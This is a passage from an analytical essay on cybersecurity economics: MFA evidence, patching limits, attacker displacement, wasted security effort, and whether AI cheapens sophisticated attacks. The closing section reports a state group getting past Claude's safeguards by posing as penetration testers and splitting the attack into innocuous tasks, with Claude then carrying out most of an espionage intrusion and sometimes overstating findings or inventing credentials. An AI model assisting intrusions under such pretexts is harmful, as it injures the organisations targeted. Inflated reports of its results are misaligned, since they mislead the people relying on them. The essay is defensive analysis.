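Woods and Seymour found an example of this problem in a study of ransomware victims, where 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the most likely explanation is that organisations with MFA were better run in other ways, such as having working backups.

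General carefulness seems unlikely to explain most of Microsoft's result. Accounts without MFA were about 127 times as likely to be compromised as accounts with it. A hidden difference between the two groups could explain all of this only if it multiplied the risk by at least 127, even if every account without MFA had it and no account with MFA did. With the equal weights described above, the ratio falls to about 11, which is still a lot to attribute to general carefulness. The test on leaked passwords also suggests that most of the effect comes from MFA itself.

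Some of the protection credited to MFA may come from disabling older email protocols. These protocols don't support MFA, so administrators who require it have a good reason to disable them. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported Microsoft's finding that almost all password-spray attacks used these protocols, and that disabling them cut the likelihood of an account takeover by two-thirds.

Attackers may also switch to people who don't use MFA. MFA would then protect its users, but the total number of victims would fall by less than the comparison suggests, or not at all. Microsoft counted about 1.2 million compromised accounts in January 2020, and Meyer and colleagues' estimates for 2022 come to about 1.4 million a month, despite the large rise in MFA adoption. This is only weak evidence that attackers were concentrating on accounts without MFA, because the two counts used different methods and the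 number of accounts may have grown.

### Why MFA looks weaker across whole companies

Insurers and brokers can compare a company's controls with its later claims. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of security controls, eleven of them from industry. In one, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested eleven controls. Companies that used "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Hardening means removing or locking down whatever an attacker could use, such as unneeded services. The next best control had a ratio of 2.92, and MFA had the smallest effect.

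This looks like a contradiction of Microsoft's findings, but an account and a company are different things to protect. Suppose attackers have working passwords for 50 of a company's accounts, and MFA fails on each with a probability of 1.44%, the overall failure rate in Microsoft's test of leaked passwords. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one attacker gets in is

1 − 0.9856^50 ≈ 0.52.

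MFA would have stopped nearly every attempt, but the company would still have about an even chance of an intrusion. A forgotten account without MFA, like Colonial's, would raise that chance, and the company would still report the same thing to its broker. Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers, because many of the clients are large organisations. Marsh tested each control separately, so differences between the companies could have distorted any of its results.

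Fast patching was consistently linked to fewer insurance claims. In two studies that matched Marsh's claims to outside scans of companies' networks, patching speed was the second strongest predictor of a claim. Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to. Woods and Seymour were affiliated with Coalition, which has a commercial interest in such findings, but the other studies had similar results.

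Fast patching may partly be a sign of a competent IT department. Company size also matters. In one study of claims, revenue was the best predictor. Another study covered abuse of hosting companies' networks, such as phishing sites. The number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3 percentage points more.

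This evidence does not show that any single control prevents most breaches. Credential abuse appeared at some stage in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so MFA with a 98.6% success rate would prevent only about 38% of the total, even if every credential abuse case depended on a login it could protect. The basic controls together could prevent more. By the earlier rough calculation, about 59% of breaches begin with mundane attacks if zero-days make up 22% of exploitation cases, so the controls would need to stop about 85% of mundane attacks to prevent a majority of all breaches. An organisation that applies the controls everywhere could plausibly achieve that, but few seem to apply them so widely.

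### Why known flaws stay open

According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% entirely unfixed and fixed the remaining 58% or so on some machines but not others. This is a strict standard, because a flaw doesn't count as fully fixed if even one laptop is missed.

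The 43-day median for a full fix presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If so, it makes patching look faster than it is.

Hylender and colleagues have long suspected that limited capacity is the cause. To test this, they followed more than a billion records from one scanning company. Each record, or instance, is one KEV flaw on one machine. The last column and some of the percentages below are calculated from their figures.

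| Year | Instances | Still open after 28 days | Fixed within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 45% | 38 million |
| 2024 | 296 million | 27% | 216 million |
| 2025 | 527 million | 35% | 343 million |

It is hard to blame negligence for organisations falling further behind in 2025. They fixed about 59% more instances within four weeks than in 2024, but fell behind because the number of instances grew by 78%, even though the number of organisations in the data barely changed. They also fixed more instances before the flaw entered the KEV catalogue, about 64 million compared with 49 million, although these made up a smaller share of the total.

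The share of vulnerabilities still open after seven days stayed between 60% and 70%, whatever the volume or the maturity of the organisation. If carelessness were the main cause, we would expect well-run organisations to do clearly better. Hylender and colleagues suggest that this may be something like a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organisations can do it.

The limit may not be so firm. An instance is a poor measure of work, because one automatic update can fix the same flaw on 10,000 laptops. The load looks much lighter when counted by distinct flaws. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws in 2025, or about one every three weeks, though these were on top of all its other patches. Between 2022 and 2024, the share still open after four weeks also fell from 45% to 27%, even as the volume quadrupled. So organisations may face a limit on how much they can patch in the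 first week, but apparently not in the first month. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a company decides how many people to employ on patching and how much downtime to accept.

### Making the work smaller

If capacity is the problem, telling organisations to try harder will achieve little, but they can reduce their workload, for instance by patching selectively. About a third of KEV flaws showed no recent exploitation activity, so an organisation could reasonably patch those last. It would still have to rank the rest, using criteria such as how recently attackers used each flaw and whether outsiders can reach the affected machine.

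Hardening can eliminate some patching work, because services that have been removed don't need patches. This may be one reason hardening did so well in Marsh's data.

Automatic updates help most with ordinary computers. One very small charity-sector employer told Pye Tait that Windows would install a patch automatically if staff had not done so within seven days, and that the organisation had set its own limit of two days. But automatic updates can't protect machines once the vendor stops issuing patches, so somebody has to find and replace them. A large company in the same evaluation had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and said that nobody would have been monitoring them without Cyber Essentials.

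Safer defaults can reach organisations that would never take part in a certification scheme. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible British organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024. Take-up is lowest among the smallest firms. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reports about 52 certificates issued for every 100 large employers in the year to June 2026, but only 1.4 for every 100 firms with fewer than ten staff.

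Woods and Seymour doubt that governments can fix this by mandating particular controls, because the benefit depends on how well an organisation implements them. They would rather governments funded things that make patching more efficient, such as the KEV catalogue. Their objection applies less to requirements on suppliers, who can implement a control once for all their customers. Meyer and colleagues recommend turning MFA on by default for commercial accounts, so that a ten-person firm with no IT staff would have it unless someone turned it off.

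## What do attackers do when the easy routes are closed?

If every ten-person firm had MFA by default, stolen passwords would be worth much less, and attackers who use them would have to stop or try something else. Breach counts can't show which they would do, because they cover only attacks on today's defences. A method may be rare because it is difficult, or because attackers haven't needed it yet. For example, the Russian intelligence service that put a back door into SolarWinds' software in 2020 had more advanced methods available, but it got into Microsoft three years later by guessing a password.

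When an attacker shifts to another method or target, criminologists call it displacement. How much displacement to expect depends largely on what the attacker hopes to gain.

### A cheap route and an expensive one

Suppose a mundane attack costs $1,000 and an exotic one $100,000, and each succeeds half the time. The $1,000 is realistic, since access brokers typically ask $700 to $1,300 for a way into a company, but the $100,000 is invented. The expected profit is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost. Now suppose potential victims introduce MFA and patch faster, which cuts the mundane attack's chance of success to 1%.

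| Prize | Mundane attack, 50% success | Mundane attack, 1% success | Exotic attack, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $24,000 | −$500 | −$75,000 |
| $150,000 | $74,000 | $500 | −$25,000 |
| $5 million | $2,499,000 | $49,000 | $2,400,000 |

Before the change, the mundane attack is the best choice for every prize. Afterwards, an attacker seeking $50,000 would lose money with either attack, so he leaves. An attacker seeking $5 million switches to the exotic attack and loses only about 4% of his expected profit. An attacker seeking $150,000 keeps using the mundane attack, though it is barely profitable. With these numbers, leaving makes sense for prizes below $100,000, and switching makes sense above about $202,000.

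In a hypothetical group of 1,000 attackers, 990 are after $50,000 and ten are after $5 million. At first they cause about 500 breaches, all mundane. After the change they cause five, all exotic. The exotic share rises from zero to 100%, even though the number of breaches falls by 99%. Losses fall only by half, from about $50 million to $25 million. Someone who saw data from only one period could wrongly conclude that exotic attacks don't matter (from the earlier data) or that basic controls don't work (from the later data).

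The example allows each attacker one attempt. If attackers could keep trying and each attempt were independent, a mundane method with a 1% chance of success would take 100 attempts on average and cost $100,000. An exotic method would take two attempts on average and cost $200,000, so a patient attacker would stay with the mundane one. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because a password that MFA has blocked once will probably fail again.

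The example also assumes that every exotic attack costs the full $100,000, but groups like CL0P spread the cost of one secret flaw over many victims. If the flaw works on half of all targets, an attacker seeking $50,000 from each can expect a profit with five targets. Whether an exotic attack is worthwhile therefore depends on the total prize from all the victims an attacker can reach.

In a model by Böhme and Moore (2010), attackers move to the next cheapest attack until every remaining one costs more than it would gain them. The model has 25 possible attacks. In each round, the defender decides what to block and the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The cheapest attack costs $15,000, each further one costs about $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knew all the costs would block the 11 cheapest attacks and then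 suffer none, although 14 remained open. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the twelfth attack would cost $26,000 and gain $25,000.

Real defenders don't know these costs. With moderate uncertainty, the best strategy in the model is to block nine attacks, wait to see where attackers go next, and accept a successful attack in about 6% of rounds. This gives a return on security spending of 53%, compared with 31% for a defender who must decide everything at the start. The strategy makes sense when an attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, but not if a single attack could ruin the defender.

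### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Payment cards are Böhme and Moore's main real-world example. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs and chip cards, fraud in shops fell. Criminals kept copying cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protections. They also made more purchases where the seller never saw the card, such as online purchases. The banks did not foresee how quickly this would happen. Many later gave customers card readers that check the PIN for online transactions.

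Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of the rise in online fraud would have happened without chip cards. That growth doesn't explain the withdrawals abroad, which look like clear displacement. In both cases the criminals avoided the chip and didn't need to defeat it.

### Getting round MFA

MFA protects the moment of login, so attackers have looked for ways to act before or after it. After login, a website gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. An attacker who steals the token can often act as the user without a password or a second proof. If the second proof is a button on a phone, an attacker who has the password can also send repeated login prompts until the user approves one by mistake or to make the prompts stop.

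Stealing session tokens and sending repeated login prompts are mundane attacks, because standard defences exist. For example, tokens can expire quickly, and a login can require the user to type a number from the screen instead of pressing a button. Neither Verizon nor Mandiant lists these methods separately in its ranking of how attackers first get in, so it is hard to say how fast they are growing.

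Attackers can also get MFA reset by deceiving the help desk. Mandiant describes a criminal group, active since at least early 2022, that overlaps with what public reports call Scattered Spider. Its members pose as employees and ask help desks to reset passwords and change MFA settings. If the help desk registers the caller's phone, the caller can then complete MFA as the employee. In a separate campaign in the first half of 2025, callers persuaded employees to authorise an attacker's version of a legitimate business application, which gave the attackers access to company data.

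The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) seems to have been of this kind. Hackers got in on 17 April and the company detected them two days later, according to The Star's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by third-party impersonation* (2025). The chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that they had used a "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S Chair Details Ransomware Attack, Declines to Confirm if Payment Was Made* reports that others have linked the attack to Scattered Spider, using the infrastructure of the DragonForce ransomware operation. Norman was more careful, saying that DragonForce was believed to be the instigator, working through an intermediary, and that attackers never send a letter signed "Scattered Spider" (The Grocer).

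M&S expected the cyberattack to cost it £300 million in operating profit, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. Impersonation, however skilful, still counts as mundane here because a strict identity check is a standard defence. But attackers have to prepare for each victim, which makes sense against a company that could lose so much from weeks of disruption but would rarely be worth the trouble for one person's mailbox.

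### From email to the telephone

Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Attackers seem to have switched from one to the other. Mandiant notes that automated controls are much less effective against a live conversation than against email.

Google refined its phishing categories in 2025, which may explain part of the latest fall in email phishing. Email and voice phishing together made up 17% of cases that year, the same as email phishing alone in 2023, so attackers may have changed how they deceive people more than how often they do it. Logins with stolen credentials also fell by seven percentage points in 2025, while exploits stayed at about a third of cases. If attackers were giving up email and passwords for secret flaws, the share of exploits should have risen.

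The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows less change. Phishing stayed at 16%, but the report describes pretexting's share as roughly unchanged in one place and substantially higher in another. The clearer change was in the victims, since several high-profile ransomware attacks began with pretexting.

Simulated attacks by phone and text message had a median success rate 40% higher than those by email, but the rates were only about 2% and 1.4%, a gap that looks too small to justify the extra work of a call. The comparison also includes only 35 phone and text campaigns, compared with 8,395 by email. However, the simulations probably understate the advantage of calling, because companies normally let their own test emails through their filters, which real attackers can't count on.

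### Around the browser

Browsers' share of zero-days has shrunk. Charrier and colleagues counted 39 zero-days in operating systems in 2025, up from 31 in 2024 and 33 in 2023, and another 21 in security and networking products. These totals alone don't show that attackers switched from browsers to other targets, because different attackers might be behind them.

The ways attackers escape from a browser are better evidence. In earlier years, they sometimes exploited flaws in the browser's sandbox itself. All the 2025 escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed went through the operating system or the hardware instead, for example through the software for a phone's graphics chip. The attackers still wanted to get out of the browser, but they went around its defences. Most of them were probably like the attacker after $5 million, since an exploit chain for a modern phone is expensive.

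Attackers with less money can persuade the user to run the malicious program. In a technique called ClickFix, a web page disguised as a check that the visitor is human, or as a fix for a technical problem, displays instructions to enter a command. This requires no flaw in the browser. According to Mandiant, Google identified dozens of groups using ClickFix in 2025, but it made up only about 2.7% of the attacks blocked in browsers in Verizon's data.

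### How much crime moves elsewhere?

Attackers adapted in all these cases, but those who gave up would leave no such trail. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. According to the detailed results in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators checked 572 times for displacement, in which offenders switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. They found it in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where the measure did not apply. They checked specifically for a change of method 49 times and found it 11 times.

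The 26% is how often displacement occurred, not the share of crime that moved. If a measure prevents 100 burglaries on one street and 20 more occur on the next, displacement has occurred, but there are still 80 fewer burglaries overall. In the 13 studies that allowed such a comparison, the measures prevented more crime on average than they displaced. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) also argues that many offenders give up once an easy target is gone.

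Displacement is probably more common online. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that career criminals and people who want money are the most likely to look for another target, and that offenders tend to stay close to places and methods they know. Many online attackers are professionals who want money, and distance hardly matters to them. They can also buy access and tools they couldn't produce themselves. But criminals who want money don't always switch targets. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime there fell, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to robbing banks or to other kinds of robbery.

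Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an economic reason to expect attackers to leave. Most internet users escape harm each year even though many have poor security. An attacker who targets huge numbers of people needs a method that is profitable on average, and most methods aren't. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account. If each name costs $1 to find and one in 10,000 opens an account worth $500, a million names would cost $1 million and bring in $50,000.

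Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes attacks that take little extra effort as targets are added, such as mass email, from those that need work on each target. An attacker using the second kind must choose targets well. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and he needs one success in 20 attempts, he has to find signs that are about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

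Such signs are hard to find for ordinary households, but a large company's revenue is often public. Attackers who move from email to telephone calls should therefore leave most people alone and concentrate on victims like M&S, at least until AI makes the calls cheap. Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money, so it doesn't apply to a spy agency, which doesn't need to make a profit.

Defenders can also reduce what attackers gain. In the example above, if good backups cut the $5 million ransom to $150,000, the exotic attack would lose money too. Hylender and colleagues report that 69% of ransomware victims in their data did not pay in 2025, up from 65%, and that the median payment also fell. Some attackers are adapting to this too. Mandiant finds that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups and the other systems a victim needs for recovery.

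### Have attackers turned to exotic methods?

A few criminals seem to have switched to zero-days. In July 2025, the group that overlaps with Evil Corp used one to get in, the first time Charrier and colleagues had seen it do so. But others were exploiting the same flaw, so the group may simply have had an easy chance to buy or copy an exploit. Criminals' overall use of zero-days has not clearly risen since 2023.

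Verizon's figures show exploitation of software flaws rising as credential abuse fell, which could mean that MFA is pushing attackers from passwords to software flaws. But part of the change may come from how Verizon collected its cases, and many of the exploited flaws probably had patches. Organisations leave so many known flaws unpatched that an attacker who can't get past MFA can often use one of those, and has little reason to buy a secret one.

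The present data therefore give little evidence of what attackers would do if organisations closed both routes. Investigators could learn more by recording which controls each victim had and comparing attack methods across victims with different controls. If attackers save exotic methods for when they need them, those methods should make up a larger share of breaches at organisations that patch quickly and use MFA everywhere. The comparison should allow for the value of the target, because well-defended organisations often have more worth stealing.

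## Does attention to sophisticated attacks waste defenders' effort?

Because most attackers still have easier options than a secret flaw, some security experts conclude that their own field worries about the wrong things. James Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, made this complaint in a humorous essay, *This World of Ours*. He divided all adversaries into "Mossad or not-Mossad", the Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. He argued that a good password and some caution with emails will probably be enough against not-Mossad, but that nothing will stop the Mossad. On this view, most people don't need protection from sophisticated attacks, and it can't save the rest. Mickens wanted the researchers who study remote attacks on pacemakers to work instead on passwords that people can remember.

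Two years later, an attacker gave the complaint some support. Rob Joyce (2016), then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave a talk called *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* at a security conference. According to Motherboard, he said that states don't rely on zero-days, because "persistence and focus will get you in" and other routes are easier, less risky and often more productive. An employee might bring in a home laptop on which the children had downloaded games the night before, or a company might briefly give a supplier remote access to fix faulty software, an opening the NSA was willing to wait for. Government Technology reports that he thought state hackers were more likely to slip database commands into a website's input or use phishing than a zero-day.

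Joyce knew the subject first-hand, but he also had a reason to play down zero-days, because critics were attacking the NSA for keeping flaws secret instead of getting them fixed. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016) repeats his remark with some scepticism. He was also talking about big corporate networks, where one careless employee among thousands may be enough to let an attacker in, whereas a spy targeting one careful person's phone has fewer openings.

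Joyce's talk also undermines the part of Mickens's joke about state attackers. If state hackers mostly use mundane methods, then basic controls hinder them too, and the talk's announced subject was which practices frustrate attackers most. But those controls have to be complete. International Business Times quotes Joyce as saying that his teams look and look for an "esoteric kind of edge case".

### What advice costs the people who follow it

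Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research put numbers on wasted effort. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. If an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and costs each victim *H*, advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* is worth following only if

cost per user < Δ*p* × *H*.

Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year and assumed that each victim spends ten hours sorting it out. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Following advice to check web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as users lose to phishing, even if the advice worked perfectly.

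These figures are for consumers, whose banks usually refund stolen money. An employee's password can expose a whole company, as at Change Healthcare, so *H* may be millions of dollars and the same minute a day could be worth spending. Herley's examples of password rules, phishing, and browser warnings about a site's certificate are also all mundane, so his paper shows that people can waste effort on common threats too. But he adds that for very rare attacks, it may be impossible to design advice worth every user's time.

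Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why such advice piles up. A successful attack can prove that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that it is secure, because an attack may still come. For example, Herley used a six-character password at one online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that passwords must have at least twelve characters to be safe. New attacks can therefore add measures to the list, but no observation can justify removing one.

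Softer claims, such as that a measure "improves security", have much the same problem. If people who follow the advice fare no better than others, its defenders can reply that it is a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect a difference. Both replies may be correct, but if every measure can be defended this way, nobody can rank them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. But as Herley points out, nobody can ever find a counterexample to the claim that a measure is necessary.

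His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, "If ransomware encrypts every connected machine, we can restore the patient records within two days" is much easier to test than "Offline backups improve security," and may turn out to be false.

### Is effort going to the wrong places?

Neither Mickens nor Herley shows how much effort goes into defending against sophisticated attacks. Mickens doesn't count research papers, and neither examines companies' budgets. Showing that effort is misallocated would require spending figures for each kind of defence and estimates of the losses that moving the money would prevent. The studies below measure advice and publicity, which are easier to collect data on than spending but only loosely related to it.

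In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) identified 374 distinct pieces of advice for ordinary users and asked 41 professional experts to rate them. The experts considered 89% of the advice effective and placed 118 pieces among the top five things a user should do. Three experts rated each piece, so the 118 combines many people's priorities, but it still means that they agreed very little on what users should do first. Some experts also thought it harmful not to change passwords regularly, although US government guidance had by then stopped recommending regular changes.

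This is good evidence that users get too much advice in no useful order, as we would expect from Herley's argument. But it is weak evidence that exotic threats crowd out mundane ones, because a list could be far too long even if all its advice were about passwords and updates.

Threat reports, in which security companies describe attacks they have investigated, fit Mickens's complaint better. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 629 public reports from such companies and 71 from independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2018. They argue that the companies' reports are mainly marketing. A researcher at one company told them that a case needs "something unique", such as a zero-day, to get into a public report. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, a group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, only nine mentioned phishing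 for passwords, although the group used it in some of its best-known operations. Nobody knows what share of APT28's attacks involved phishing, so it is unclear how much the reports understate it.

The same study found that the reports also neglected some sophisticated attacks. Only eight of the 629 commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular people, and only 13% discussed any threat to civil society (activists, journalists and similar groups). This kind of spyware is often highly sophisticated. The companies probably wrote little about it because its victims can't afford their products. The reports therefore favoured unusual attacks on rich organisations, and an activist reading them would have learned too little about both phishing and spyware. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that when organisations set security priorities, they should allow for the threats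 these reports leave out.

### The next $20,000

Even if the evidence showed that defenders spend more on exotic attacks than their frequency would suggest, that wouldn't prove the money was wasted. Money should go where the next dollar reduces expected losses most, and a company may already block the most common method of attack well.

A hypothetical company uses MFA on every account but still has a 4% chance each year of a breach through a stolen login and a 1% chance of one through a zero-day in its VPN gateway. Either breach would cost $5 million, and the company has $20,000 a year to spend.

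More password training might cut the 4% to 3.8%, which would save an average of $10,000 a year, half of what the training costs. The company could instead separate the gateway from its file servers, so that an intruder who takes over the gateway can reach much less. If this reduces the cost of a gateway breach to $1 million, it saves $40,000 a year. The company should therefore spend the money on defending against the rarer attack, even though stolen logins remain four times as likely to cause a breach.

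A company without MFA would reach a different answer. If its chance of a breach through a stolen login were 20%, and MFA would cut that to 4%, MFA would save $800,000 a year, and the gateway could wait. The breach reports describe many companies in this position, which is why "fix the basics first" is usually good advice. (Both examples leave out the possibility that different attacks cost different amounts, and that attackers who fail at the login will try the gateway.)

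Separating the network may also limit the damage from a stolen login. If it reduces those losses by the same proportion, it saves another $160,000 a year. The company would have bought the protection because it feared zero-days, but 80% of the benefit would come from limiting the damage of mundane attacks.

Offline backups have a similar advantage, since they would have sped up Change Healthcare's recovery however the attackers had got in. Neither measure works against every attack. Backups can't undo the theft of files, and separating networks wouldn't have helped the victims of the Oracle and Snowflake campaigns. But it makes little sense to count such measures as effort spent on only mundane or only exotic attacks.

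### It depends on who is defending

A small clinic can do almost nothing about a secret flaw in its software. It has nobody who could find one, and asking doctors to read threat reports would fail Herley's test. It should turn on MFA and automatic updates and keep an offline copy of its patient records. Sophisticated attacks are most likely to reach it through a supplier. It would then mainly need a way to keep working without that supplier, as doctors needed when Change went offline.

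A large cloud provider holds data for millions of people, so a state has good reason to spend months trying to break in. The provider needs basic defenses everywhere, because an attacker like Joyce will look for the one forgotten test account, as Russian intelligence did at Microsoft. It also needs people looking for secret flaws and tampered software, since few of its customers could detect either.

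Some people often face attacks that are rare for everyone else. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada with a satirical YouTube channel. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Citizen Lab linked the infection to an operator associated with the Saudi government. Abdulaziz had been using the phone to plan a campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul that October.

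Averages for the whole population understate the risk to someone in Khashoggi's position. Suppose a government with 50 million citizens infects 500 phones. The average citizen's risk is 1 in 100,000. But if the government picks all its targets from 5,000 known critics, each critic's risk is 1 in 10.

Journalists still have to worry about mundane attacks. Another Citizen Lab investigation described how attackers phished the journalist David Satter, stole his emails and published them with false material mixed in. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in the wider campaign, second only to governments at 24%. Mickens's advice would have helped Satter, who could have used ordinary protection against phishing. It would not have helped Abdulaziz, who needed specialists and was lucky that some were already studying how governments used Pegasus.

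### A few specialists working for everyone

These differences suggest that most people should hear very little about exotic attacks, while a few specialists should work on them full time, especially attacks on the systems that everyone else relies on.

Suppose a cloud provider with ten million customers employs 20 specialists at a total cost of $6 million a year, or 60 cents per customer. If a major compromise would cost the average customer $100, the total loss would be $1 billion. The team pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of such a compromise by 0.6 percentage points. Asking every customer to spend a minute a day on security instead would take up time worth about $880 million a year at $14.50 an hour, the rate Herley used in 2009.

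Herley also distinguishes security mistakes that waste effort mostly once from those that keep wasting it. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen. If something simpler would have been good enough, the waste would be mostly the one-time work of analysing and building Diffie-Hellman, whereas a pointless password rule wastes a little of everybody's time for as long as it lasts.

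Https, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, stops ordinary thieves from reading passwords on a shared network, and its users don't need to understand how it works. Mickens mocks it because it wouldn't stop the Mossad. Broken encryption rarely appears in breach reports. This could mean that cryptographers have spent decades on a problem few attackers care about, or that they solved it well enough to make attackers use other methods.

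Sometimes the specialists are missing. XZ Utils depended on one volunteer, and paying a second trustworthy maintainer would have cost very little per user. It would also have taken little away from the clinic's security, because someone who can review compression software usually wouldn't otherwise be setting up MFA for doctors. The trade-off that Mickens complains about applies more within a single budget, or among researchers who could choose either subject.

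It is very hard to tell whether specialists are succeeding, which weakens the case for them. Suppose the cloud provider's team cuts the annual chance of a major compromise from 1% to 0.4%. The provider would then have a 96% chance of getting through a decade without one, compared with 90% without the team. A decade without a major compromise is therefore almost no evidence that the $6 million a year was well spent.

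Herley's remedy helps with part of this. The provider can give hired testers control of one server and see whether they reach customer data before the team notices. This would show how well the team handles an attack once it has begun, but the team's value also depends on how often attacks would begin, which the test would not show.

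## Will AI make sophisticated attacks as cheap as mundane ones?

Most people can leave defending against exotic attacks to a few specialists only while those attacks stay expensive. If AI made them cheap, attackers might start using secret software flaws against a small clinic, which they wouldn't waste one on today.

An attacker who uses a secret flaw has to find the flaw, build an exploit that works reliably, run the intrusion and stay hidden. A mundane attacker skips most of the first two steps because somebody else has already found the flaw or stolen the password. The effect of AI therefore depends heavily on which steps it makes cheaper.

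In the earlier example, a mundane attack costs $1,000 and an exotic one costs $100,000. Suppose the $100,000 covers $50,000 for finding the flaw, $20,000 for the exploit, $20,000 for running the intrusion and $10,000 for staying hidden. The target is a well-defended company with a prize of $50,000. A mundane attack on it succeeds 1% of the time and an exotic one 50% of the time.

| | Cost of mundane attack | Cost of exotic attack | Expected profit, mundane | Expected profit, exotic |
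|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1,000 | $100,000 | −$500 | −$75,000 |
| AI makes running the intrusion and staying hidden 90% cheaper | $100 | $73,000 | $400 | −$48,000 |
| AI makes all four parts 90% cheaper | $100 | $10,000 | $400 | $15,000 |

In the second row, the exotic attack costs 730 times as much as the mundane one, up from 100 times. Attackers who had given up come back with mundane attacks, since 1,000 attempts would cost $100,000 and bring in about $500,000. In the third row, the exotic attack still costs 100 times as much as the mundane one, but it is now more profitable. Exotic attacks could therefore become common without becoming as cheap as mundane ones.

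### What banned users asked AI to do

These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence on each part of the cost. Much of it comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic gave Verizon data for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* on 793 people or groups that Anthropic had sanctioned between March 2025 and February 2026 for using Claude in malicious hacking. It sorted their activity using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

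The median actor sought help with 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Most of the techniques were well known, with a median of 55 malicious programs or tools already using them. Under 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique, one with at most one known tool. Hylender and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

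However, this measure would miss the change that matters most here. An attack that used an AI-discovered zero-day in web-facing software would still count as ordinary, because breaking in through flaws in such software is a common technique with many tools.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 banned accounts from almost the same period. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. So most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to run an intrusion. (Some may have done the later work by hand or with another company's model.)

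That was changing within the year. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk by adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. But requests to explore a victim's accounts and to copy out data automatically became more common, while requests to develop tools became less common.

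This shift was mostly from low to medium risk, so it doesn't show in Verizon's version of the data, which combines the two levels and puts over 99% of the actors in them.

### Running an intrusion with little labour

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an attack in which AI carried out most of the intrusion. It reports that a Chinese state group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms testing clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself.

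Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes each, one operator could approve attacks on all 30 targets in five hours.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available testing tools, so it saved labour and did not need new techniques. It still needed people to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

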